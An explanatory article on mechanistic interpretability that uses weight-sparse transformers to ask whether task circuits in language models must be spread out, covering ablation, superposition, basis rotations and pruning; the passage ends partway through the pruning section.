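# Weight-sparse training as a test of whether task circuits must be spread out

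## Circuits in a transformer and how they are found

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers automatically, so even the people who train a model don't know how it does a given task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out by examining the network's internal computation. Much of it consists of looking for circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out one task, such as closing a quotation mark or making a verb agree with its subject.

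Circuits in ordinary transformers tend to be large, even for tasks that a one-line program could do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with nearly all weights fixed at zero, and the circuit for one such task had only about a dozen parts. Circuits in ordinary transformers might be large because the tasks require it, because the models have limited width, because training never rewards compactness, or because of how researchers find and count the parts.

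### One prompt through a transformer

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, so the next piece of text after `print("hello` should be `")` and not `')`. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the obvious method, which is to record which quote opened the string and reproduce it at the end.

The model first splits the text into tokens, here `print`, `("` and `hello`. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding. At each position, the token's embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each coordinate of the residual stream is called a residual channel, and most of Gao and colleagues' models have 2,048 of them. This view of the transformer as a set of parts around a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*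 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Each layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Blocks only add to the stream, so its final state is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets researchers split a model's output into contributions from single parts.

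The MLP works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual channels and passes it through a function that keeps large positive values and flattens negative ones to around zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by a second set of weights and adds the products back to the channels. For example, a neuron that responds only to tokens with a double quote could add 1 to some channel at the position of `("`. If the string had opened with a single quote, that channel would have stayed at 0.

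This record is at the second token, but the model makes its prediction at the third. Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes a short query, key and value vector at every position. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another weight matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

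Suppose the query at `hello` scores 4 against the key at `("` and 0 against the other two keys. The softmax then gives `("` a weight of about 0.96. If the value at `("` is 1, copied from the quote channel, and the other values are 0, the head's average is 0.96 for a double-quoted string and 0 for a single-quoted one. This makes the quote type available at `hello`, where the model needs it.

Finally, the model multiplies the last position's residual vector by an output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit of `")` is 3 higher than that of `')`, then `")` is about 20 times as likely. Circuit researchers often use this logit difference to measure how well a model does a task.

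### Nodes and edges

A circuit is a piece of the graph that these computations form. The nodes of the graph are parts of the model, and the edges are the routes by which one part affects another. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Gao and colleagues divide it as finely as the weight matrices allow. Each node is one neuron, one attention channel (a single coordinate of a query, key or value), or one read from or write to a residual channel, and each edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

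Most earlier work divides models into larger parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, so one edge can stand for thousands of individual weights. Pythia-160m, a small open model, has 11,467 edges by this count. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single neurons but counts the same neuron separately at each token position. Comparing edge counts across papers therefore means little without checking what the edges connect.

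### Ablation

Researchers test whether a node matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the value it takes on a given prompt) with a fixed value and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation allows two tests of a proposed circuit.

One test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. If the intact model gives `")` a probability of 95% after `print("hello`, and the circuit alone still gives it 93%, the circuit is sufficient for the task. The other test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the probability falls to 50%, which is chance between the two closing tokens, the circuit is necessary.

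A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, or the reverse. If two heads both copy the quote type to the last position, either one may be sufficient (together with the neuron that supplies the record), but neither is necessary, because the other still copies the quote type without it. Such backup parts are common in trained transformers. The embedding of `("` is necessary, because the model cannot determine which quote opened the string without it, but it is not sufficient, because on its own it has no effect at the last position. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

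Researchers usually report the two tests as fractions. Arora and colleagues take the model's average performance m (for them, the logit difference) and set it against a baseline in which they ablate every node:

score = (m with the ablation − m baseline) / (m intact − m baseline).

If the intact model has a logit difference of 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit alone reaches 3.6, the circuit scores 0.9 on the first test. If the model without the circuit reaches only 0.2, it scores 0.05 on the second test, where lower is better. The first score is called faithfulness. It compares only answers, so a circuit could score well while reaching them differently from the intact model.

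The replacement value also matters. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some body of text. For example, a neuron's activation might be 3.1 inside strings and 2.9 everywhere else. Later layers may rely on a steady contribution of about 3, and zero ablation removes both that contribution and the small difference that carries information. The model may then fail for a reason unrelated to strings. Many researchers prefer mean ablation because it keeps the steady contribution and removes only the variation.

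A third option is to replace the activation with the one from a second prompt, for instance the same line with a single quote. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were incomplete. If a part has the same activation on both prompts, the swap does not change it, so the test cannot show that the task depends on it.

### Searching for the circuit

A model has too many possible subgraphs to test them all. ACDC, a widely used search method, starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it swaps in the signal from a corrupted prompt and permanently deletes the edge if the model's output distribution stays within a set threshold of the original. Faster methods use gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once, then keep the highest-scoring edges. Other researchers, including Gao and colleagues, train an on-off mask over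 the nodes.

Thesizes and accuracies of the circuits found depend heavily on the search method and its threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a copying task, where the model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to output D. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three. In the models above 160 million parameters, the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the intact model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a gradient method recovered 2 to 15%. Anyone using only the gradient method would have concluded that the task needs a much bigger circuit.

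They also found that the test can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of each selected component, even when the search picked only some of them. Doing this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for large circuits is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons or channels by letting the features overlap. A feature here is anything the model keeps track of, such as whether the current token is inside a string.

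Suppose a model has to store three features, A, B and C, in two channels, and each is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others. Two channels make a plane, and three directions fit into it at angles of 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only A is active, the channels hold (1, 0). A neuron that reads along A's direction gets 1. Neurons that read along B and C get −0.5 each, but they output 0 because neurons set negative values to zero, so all three features are read correctly. When A and B are both active, the channels hold (0.5, 0.87), and both features read as 0.5, half their proper strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every feature reads as 0. But two or more are active together on only about 3 tokens in 10,000, so the third feature adds very little error. Spaces with many dimensions can fit far more extra features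 this way, because they have many more almost-perpendicular directions than dimensions, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Sharing channels adds parts to a circuit. If B had its own channel, it would need only one write and one read. In the shared arrangement it needs two of each, and because the first channel also carries part of A and part of C, ablating that channel disturbs all three. In a model with thousands of channels, a single feature may be spread across hundreds of them.

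Gao and colleagues name superposition as one hypothesised cause of the tangle in dense models (models trained in the ordinary way, with almost all weights nonzero). Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Its best-known sign is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

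### The size of circuits in dense models

Subject-verb agreement depends on one bit, whether the subject is singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 MLP neurons to get near-perfect scores on both ablation tests. When they pruned the connections between neurons instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% on the first test. For the copying task, the ACDC circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for Pythia-160m keeps 12.2% of the graph, or about 1,400 edges between whole heads and MLP blocks. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuit keeps 2.6% of a much bigger graph, or about 2,100 edges.

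The size of a circuit depends partly on the units counted. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller, for the same task and model, when they counted the activations of MLP neurons instead of the output channels those neurons write to. A circuit can also be small because it leaves out part of the mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b through a selected set of neurons and a single attention head, which carries the subject's number to the position of the verb. The paper describes this circuit as deliberately small and incomplete, since a second head and some neurons that respond to prepositions carry the same signal.

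The circuits found in dense models still use hundreds of neurons or a thousand-odd edges, which is a lot for computing one bit or copying one token. In weight-sparse training, Gao and colleagues held nearly all of the weights at exactly zero, about 999 in 1,000 in their sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Their circuit for the quote task does it almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 edges, which makes it hard to attribute the size of the dense circuits to the task alone.

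## What it means for a circuit to have to be spread out

### Size and spread

A circuit can be large without being spread out. Suppose a model can name the city for each of a thousand airport codes. No rule leads from ORD to Chicago, so the model has to store each pair separately, and even the best possible circuit would be large. If the smallest known circuit for this task has 3,000 edges, that circuit is compact. A 900-edge circuit for closing quotes would be spread out, even though it is smaller, because Gao and colleagues found one with 9 edges.

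The spread of a circuit is its size relative to the smallest circuit known to do the same job equally well:

spread = size of the circuit / smallest size known to suffice at the same task loss.

The airport circuit has a spread of 1, and the 900-edge quote circuit has a spread of 100.

Both sizes have to be measured at the same task loss, because a more accurate circuit needs more edges. The loss is −ln p averaged over the prompts, where p is the probability of the right token. Gao and colleagues usually prune to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%, and their circuits get bigger when they prune to a lower loss.

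The sizes also have to come from the same kind of ablation. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of their work, includes a task where the model continues sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The task needed about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. Dividing one number by the other would give a spread of 10 that came entirely from the change in ablation method.

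The smallest known circuit may not be the smallest possible. If someone finds a smaller circuit, the spread of every other circuit for that task goes up, so a measured spread is a lower bound.

### Four explanations for a big circuit

Suppose the circuit for closing quotes in some dense model has 900 edges. The task itself may require a circuit that large. If so, any transformer that closes quotes correctly needs about 900 edges to do it, regardless of its width or training.

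Limited width may force a circuit to be spread out. A compact circuit for handling quotes is possible, but the model also needs its limited number of residual channels for everything else that predicting text requires, so its features must share channels. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, argues that this problem would remain even if researchers knew exactly which features a model uses. The features would still have to communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. This creates interference weights, which are connections between unrelated features.

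In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compressed a small transformer to see what happens when it has fewer channels than variables. The model computed the fraction of tokens so far that were an "x", and each of its 14 residual channels initially held one variable. The researchers froze the model's weights and trained a single matrix to map the 14 channels into fewer. With six channels, the model did the task essentially as well as before, and with fewer it did worse. In a version with eight, the variables needed for the computation mostly had their own channels, while the variables for token positions overlapped. Only one position variable is active at a time, so they can share channels with little loss. A language model has far more to store, and it may not be able to give the quote type its own channel.

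Training may also produce a larger circuit even when a compact one would fit. The usual training loss depends only on the model's predictions. Ten neurons that each add 0.1 to a channel whenever a double quote opens a string can have the same effect as one neuron that adds 1. The predictions are then identical, so the loss does not favor the single neuron.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, added a training penalty for units that are active together. The models use unusual units, with values between 0 and 1 that the model combines by operations like "A and B" or "A and not B". The penalty reduced a concept that had involved 562 units to a single unit, with no loss of quality on ordinary text, so width had not forced that concept to be spread out. Oskin notes that the penalty may make the model worse at combining concepts in unfamiliar ways, which the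 experiments did not measure.

Finally, the circuit may be compact and look big only because researchers describe it in the wrong units. The choice of units is called a basis, and a bad basis can make a circuit look much bigger than it is.

These explanations can be true together. If a better basis shrank the circuit from 900 edges to 90, and different training then shrank it from 90 to 9, each would account for a factor of 10.

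### How a change of basis turns one edge into four

Suppose a residual stream has four channels and a neuron reads only the first. The neuron multiplies the channels by a list of weights called its reading vector, here w = (1, 0, 0, 0). Only one weight is nonzero, so the neuron has one edge. If the channels hold h = (3, 1, 0, 2), the neuron receives w·h = 3.

Now multiply every vector in the stream by the matrix Q whose rows are ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). This is a rotation: it changes the coordinates of vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. The stream becomes Qh = (3, 0, 1, 2), and the reading vector becomes Qw = (½, ½, ½, ½). The neuron receives 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, exactly as before, but now it has four edges. The same is true for any h, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix and so

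(Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w·h.

Writing works the same way. A neuron that used to add 1 to the first channel now adds ½ to all four. One write and one read used to take two edges and now take eight. Each channel carries a quarter of the signal, since ½ × ½ = ¼, so a researcher who ablates channels one at a time will find that all four matter a little. Each channel also carries a share of whatever was in the other three original channels.

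In a stream with 2,048 channels, a rotation can turn one edge into 2,048 edges, each with a weight of about 0.022. A circuit with nine edges could end up with as many as 18,432.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated the residual streams of Llama-2 models with matrices of this kind to make the models easier to compress. A few channels had much larger values than the rest, which made it hard to store the values in 4 bits, and the rotation spread those large values evenly over the channels. The rotation itself leaves the model's output unchanged. Each block reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating these matrices cancels the stream's rotation. Llama-2 also rescales the stream before each block with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size, and rotation does not change that size.

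Some other models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average over all channels. That step singles out the direction in which all channels are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers must rewrite such models in RMSNorm form before they can rotate them freely.

Neurons are different because each one applies its nonlinear function separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1 and set negative values to zero. They output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by the two-channel version of Q gives (0, 1.41). The neurons leave these values unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Neurons therefore form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture itself picks out these units. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why their circuits shrank by a factor of 100 when they counted neuron activations instead of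 output channels. Such a large reduction from the choice of units alone is a good reason to take the basis explanation seriously.

Rotation cannot fully undo superposition. In the previous section's example, three features shared two channels at angles of 120 degrees. Rotation preserves angles, so it cannot give each of those features its own channel. A rotation can make a dense model's circuits compact if the model's features are perpendicular and merely tilted relative to the channels. But when the model has more features than channels, a rotation cannot make all of its circuits compact, and researchers need a larger set of learned directions.

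Weight-sparse training gives the channels a special status they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating a weight-sparse model would give it far more nonzero weights than the limit allows, so training has to find a solution that is sparse in the channels as they are. Gao and colleagues also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* notes that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if we treat the neurons and channels as the features. Sparse circuits don't imply sparse weights, since the rotated neuron above has four nonzero weights and still does only one thing.

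### The argument

Weight-sparse models bear on these explanations through an argument with six premises.

1. A weight-sparse language model does the task.
2. A small part of that model suffices for the task.
3. The intact model relies on that part.

So the task does not force circuits to be spread out.

4. Dense models of equal ability use larger circuits for the same task, fairly counted.
5. Dense models run the same algorithm.
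6. The difference in size comes from packing many features into limited width, or from training.

So the spreading in dense models is contingent: the same algorithm can run on a compact circuit.

Sufficiency (premise 2) is enough to show that the task does not require a spread-out circuit. Mean ablation replaces everything outside the circuit with constants, so what remains is itself a small transformer. If it does the task, a transformer can do the task compactly. Premise 3 supports the stronger conclusion that a working language model can do the task this way while also doing everything else. Sufficiency alone does not establish this, because a search through a large network may assemble a circuit that works in isolation but plays no such role in the intact model. The replication mentioned above found a working circuit of about 30 nodes even for a nonsense version of the pronoun task.

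Premise 4 depends heavily on the words "equal ability" and "fairly counted". A weaker model might have smaller circuits because it does the task more crudely. The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) share one 8-layer architecture and range from dense to 90% sparse, but they may still differ in ability. Gao and colleagues compared models with similar pretraining loss, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

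Counting edges can be unfair to the dense model. Suppose a pruning method removes nodes and then counts every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If 20 neurons and 50 channels remain, a dense model is counted as having 1,000 edges, even if only 30 of those weights affect the answer.

Different counts can even disagree about whether a circuit has become more compact. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) took an image-recognition transformer, removed 70 to 90% of its weights after training, and looked for the circuits behind 20 image classes. These circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than those of the original model, but they made up a larger share of the weights that were left. When one common method was used to remove 70% of the weights, the circuits also took up a larger share of the nodes. Removing weights after training evidently does not, by itself, make a model's computation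 compact.

Premise 5 is there because a dense model might need a bigger circuit to run a better algorithm. The extra edges might let it also handle nested quotes and escaped characters, for example. Compression experiments by Lindner and colleagues show that two models can give the same answers while working differently inside. Their compressed version of a transformer that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original stored each token's target position by switching on one of several channels, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as the size of a single number. If limited width can change how a model represents a variable, then dense and sparse models may differ in more than how they arrange the same parts.

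Premise 6 follows by elimination if the list of explanations is complete. The earlier premises rule out the task, an unfair count (including a bad basis) and a different algorithm, leaving width and training as the possible explanations.

The conclusion means different things depending on whether training or width is the cause. If the cause is training, a dense model of the same size could have had compact circuits. If the cause is width, that model could not have had compact circuits for everything at once, and only a wider one could. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that both contribute. They found that some concepts in their sparse models are still spread over a few nodes, and they suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous.

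### Why one example is enough

The claim that a task requires a spread-out circuit applies to every possible transformer that performs the task, so one such transformer with a compact circuit refutes it. Failing to find a compact circuit does not prove the claim, because the search may have missed one, or compact circuits for the task may exist only in models that nobody has trained.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a small dense model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer Mary over John. They found two circuits that got every answer right, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Further searching found a circuit with three edges, so failing to find a small circuit can be a misleading sign that a task needs a large one. The edges in all three circuits join whole attention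 heads and MLP blocks, so the counts are comparable.

The authors take their results as evidence that computation in language models is distributed. The two large circuits had only 96 edges in common, about 4% of their combined total. As the search found more good circuits, up to 20, the set of edges shared by all of them kept shrinking. Even with the three-edge circuit, the authors could forbid any one of its edges and still find a good circuit.

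If this is right, a model can contain a compact circuit and still be spread out in another sense, in that it has many different circuits that can each do the task. The ratio defined above would not reflect this redundancy, since it measures the size of one circuit at a time. The redundancy would be a problem for premise 3, because it would be unclear which of the circuits the model relies on. But the claim that the task forces spreading would still be false if even one of those circuits were compact.

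Showing that a task requires a spread-out circuit would take a mathematical proof that no transformer can do the task with fewer parts. Research on writing programs for transformers has produced proofs of this kind for the number of layers.

### Bracket matching as a program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average the values there, as an attention head does. If someone can write a RASP program for a task, a transformer can do the task, and the program gives a sufficient number of layers and heads.

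Brackets match if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the text is read from left to right, and the totals are equal at the end. A RASP program can check this with averages. At each position, it takes the fraction of tokens so far that are "(" and subtracts the fraction that are ")". For the string `())(`, the results are 1, 0, −⅓ and 0. The last value is 0, so the totals are equal, but the third is negative, so closing brackets outnumbered opening ones at that point and the program rejects the string. For one type of bracket, Weiss and colleagues' program needs two layers with one attention head each.

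Tracr, the software by Lindner and colleagues, compiles such programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable its own set of residual channels, so the variables don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues compiled a checker for two types of bracket, and they say a transformer could in principle learn weights like these. The checker is a counterexample to the claim that bracket matching forces spreading in every transformer, and it predates the first weight-sparse language model.

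A program's size is only an upper limit on what the task needs. Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting uses two layers, but the single-layer transformers they trained averaged 99.0% accuracy with one head and 99.9% with two. The models had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs and work out the order from the counts.

The theory is more exact about layers for C-RASP, a version of the language built around counting. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a theorem that a C-RASP program of depth k can define a formal language (a set of strings, such as those with matching brackets) if and only if a transformer with k layers and limited numerical precision can recognise it. So if no C-RASP program of depth 2 can define a formal language, no two-layer transformer with limited precision can recognise it.

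For width, the same paper gives only an upper limit of twice the number of variables in the program plus a constant. For example, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) lists a five-variable program that checks whether a string contains the letter b, for which a width of ten plus the constant is enough. The true minimum may be lower, since a transformer could store the variables in overlapping directions. A proof that a circuit must be spread out would need a minimum number of edges, which neither result gives.

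Compiled programs don't test the other explanations. A compiled bracket checker only checks brackets and has as many channels as its variables require, so it cannot show whether a compact circuit would fit in a model that also has to predict everything else in a text. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Because a compiler sets the weights, the bracket checker also cannot show what training would produce.

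Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the sizes their programs prescribed. For one type of bracket, the best of four models reached 99.67% accuracy, but its attention patterns did not match the program's. The patterns clearly matched for only one of the eight tasks. They then trained models on three of the harder tasks with an extra loss term that rewarded the program's attention patterns, and those models learned similar patterns with over 99% accuracy. Training could reach the hand-written solution when rewarded for it, but otherwise usually produced a different one. These different solutions were not necessarily more spread out, since a different attention pattern may be just as compact.

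Gao and colleagues partly fill this gap with a weight-sparse language model trained to predict Python code in general. Its bracket circuit therefore has to share the model with circuits for everything else. They did not supply an algorithm or reward a particular attention pattern, and the main pressure towards compactness was the limit on the number of nonzero weights. The resulting bracket circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, much as the RASP program does.

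## Training a weight-sparse transformer and cutting out its smallest circuits

Gao and colleagues trained transformers under a strict limit on L0, the number of nonzero weights, and then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 small coding tasks. In both the training and the search, they made choices that could shrink the circuits for reasons other than weight sparsity.

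### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context window of 256 tokens. During training, the model predicts the next token in Python code, and an optimiser called AdamW adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. After each update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, and applies the rule to biases and token embeddings too.

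Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0), and only two may stay nonzero. AdamW changes them to (0.85, −0.25, 0.3, −0.1). The program keeps the two largest in absolute value, 0.85 and 0.3, and sets the others to zero, which gives (0.85, 0, 0.3, 0). The third connection has replaced the second. It could do so because AdamW also computes updates for weights that are at zero. But a zeroed weight has to overtake a surviving one in a single step, because otherwise the program resets it to zero. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore the possible arrangements of connections more efficiently, so even more compact circuits may exist.

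All the weights can be nonzero at the start, and the allowed number falls linearly until halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models. With a target of 1 weight in 1,000, about half of the weights would still be nonzero a quarter of the way through. This schedule only helped when the researchers also raised the learning rate as L0 fell, in proportion to 1/√L0. A thousandfold drop in L0 multiplies the learning rate by about 32, on top of its usual rise and fall. Because of a bug, the embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse over a short period in the middle of training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so the researchers left it in.

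The sparsest models have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, but others keep more. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights are zero in the released model it studied. At that sparsity, an average neuron in a model with 2,048 channels has about 20 nonzero weights for reading the residual stream and 20 for writing to it, compared with 2,048 of each in a dense model of the same width.

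The training method varied between models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, which accompanies the released code, the circuit for closing quotes comes from an older model with 118 million total weights, trained by a somewhat different method that handled several values of L0 at once. The circuits for closing brackets and tracking a variable's type come from a model with 475 million.

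The limit on L0 discourages the model from spreading a computation across many neurons. Ten neurons that share the work of one need about ten times as many weights, and the model can't use those weights for anything else. Gao and colleagues also tried an older method that adds a penalty for nonzero weights to the loss instead of a hard limit. On a small test problem, the penalty gave slightly worse predictions than the limit at every level of sparsity.

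Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the pruned circuits bigger. The circuits may therefore be small partly because training stopped early, before the models had learned to handle rarer cases.

### Additions to the architecture

The models also limit how many activations can be nonzero. At every type of node, a function called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For example, a block that reads the 2,048 residual channels gets at most 512 nonzero values. In Gao and colleagues' tests, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between model quality and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

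AbsTopK complicates the experiment because activation sparsity can produce small circuits without any weight sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model with ordinary dense weights on simple children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the intact model gave "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons were enough to reach 95% of that figure. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

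These circuits are not directly comparable to Gao and colleagues'. Each one covers a single prompt, whereas a circuit in the weight-sparse models has to work for every prompt in a task. Korznikov and colleagues also counted only MLP neurons, and their limit on activations was about 250 times tighter than Gao and colleagues' limit of one in four. But their result still means that a dense model without AbsTopK is an imperfect control for a weight-sparse model with it, because the two differ in more than their weights. The effects of sparse weights and sparse activations are hard to separate completely, since sparser weights also made activations in the residual stream more concentrated.

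The model uses RMSNorm, which leaves channels that hold zero at zero. LayerNorm would first subtract the average across channels. If four channels hold (3, 0, 0, 1), their average is 1, and subtracting it gives (2, −1, −1, 0), so the two zeros become −1 and the 1 becomes 0. RMSNorm's learned scaling factors can also be multiplied into the next weight matrix without creating any new nonzero weights.

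Most of the models have attention heads with just 16 channels each, so a layer with 2,048 channels has 128 heads. Because all the channels in a head share one attention pattern, a head with many channels is more likely to mix several jobs. Gao and colleagues have only informal evidence that small heads are more specialised. Small heads also make the model slower to run.

Some models also have attention sinks. An ordinary head always spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens, even if none of them is relevant. With three irrelevant tokens that all score 0, each gets a weight of ⅓, and the head adds the average of their values to the stream. A sink adds one learned number, b, to the softmax:

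weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)).

If b is 4, each of the three tokens gets a weight of only 0.017, so the head adds almost nothing. Sinks made the attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. They also give each head a threshold that pruning does not count as a node. Without sinks, a circuit might need extra parts to do the same thing. The model with the bracket circuit has sinks, but the one with the quote circuit does not.

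The bigram table is a dense grid with one number for every pair of tokens. The model takes the row for the most recent token and adds it to the final logits. The table can store facts such as which tokens often follow `import`, so the sparse weights don't have to. It improves the loss, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has about 4.2 million entries, while the models with the lowest L0 have about 0.9 million nonzero weights.

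Pruning never removes the table, and the table doesn't count towards a circuit's size. It gives the circuit limited help in the quote task, because the last token of `print("hello` is `hello` whichever quote opened the string, so the table gives the same output in both cases. It can still help predict which tokens tend to follow a word.

### Simple code and two-way choices

OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base models generated all the training text, which consists of 25 billion tokens meant to resemble ordinary Python and 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues added the simple code in the hope of seeing interesting circuits in smaller models, and they used only that code for some of their smaller experiments. They did not test how the mix affects circuit size. If strings in the simple code rarely contain escaped or nested quotes, a model can predict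 that code well with a cruder rule, which may need a smaller circuit.

The researchers wrote the 20 tasks by hand. Each one is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, as in these examples:

| Task | Choice | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | `")` or `')` | The quote that opened it |
| Close a list | `]` or `]]` | How deeply the list is nested |
| Use a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether an earlier line made it a set or a string |
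| Open a file | `r` (read) or `w` (write) | The name of the file |
| Write a loop | `enumerate` or `range` | Whether the loop has two variables or one |

The prompts come in pairs, and in several tasks the two prompts differ in only one place, such as the opening quote in the first task. The circuit has to detect that difference and carry one bit to the end of the text. To keep tokenization simple, the researchers used quotes that follow a bracket, because `("` and `('` are always single tokens, while a quote mark without the bracket can be part of many different tokens.

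Such easy tasks are suitable for testing whether simple computations have to be spread out, but they don't show that harder ones can be compact. A few may be too easy even for testing simple computations. For example, one task is to predict whether a colon comes next, depending on whether the code has `else` or `elif`. If the prompt ends with that keyword, the bigram table could give the answer without any circuit.

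Choosing between two tokens can also be easier than the prediction the model makes in ordinary use. After `print("hello`, the string could continue with another word, so the model has to predict whether the string ends there as well as which quote would close it. In a task where the model chooses between "him" and "her", *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the replication mentioned earlier, ignored the logits of all other words when scoring circuits. A circuit could therefore score well without containing anything that predicts that a pronoun comes next.

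Hand-picked tasks may also come from an unusually tidy part of the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by sampling individual nonzero weights from the MLP layers. For each weight, they found the places in a body of text where removing it changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

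In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled weights reliably passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested two models trained on simple stories, with the same architecture but different weight sparsity. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. So the benefit of sparse weights extends beyond hand-picked tasks. But most of the nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models, so the circuits for the 20 tasks may be tidier than the rest of the network.

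### Pruning

The researchers next look for a small circuit for each task in the trained model. They freeze the model's weights and put an on-off switch, or mask, on each node. A model with 8 layers, 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons per layer has about 180,000 of these switches.

Each switch mᵢ depends on a learned number τᵢ between −1 and 1. It is 1 (on) if τᵢ is positive and 0 (off) otherwise. If xᵢ is the node's normal activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

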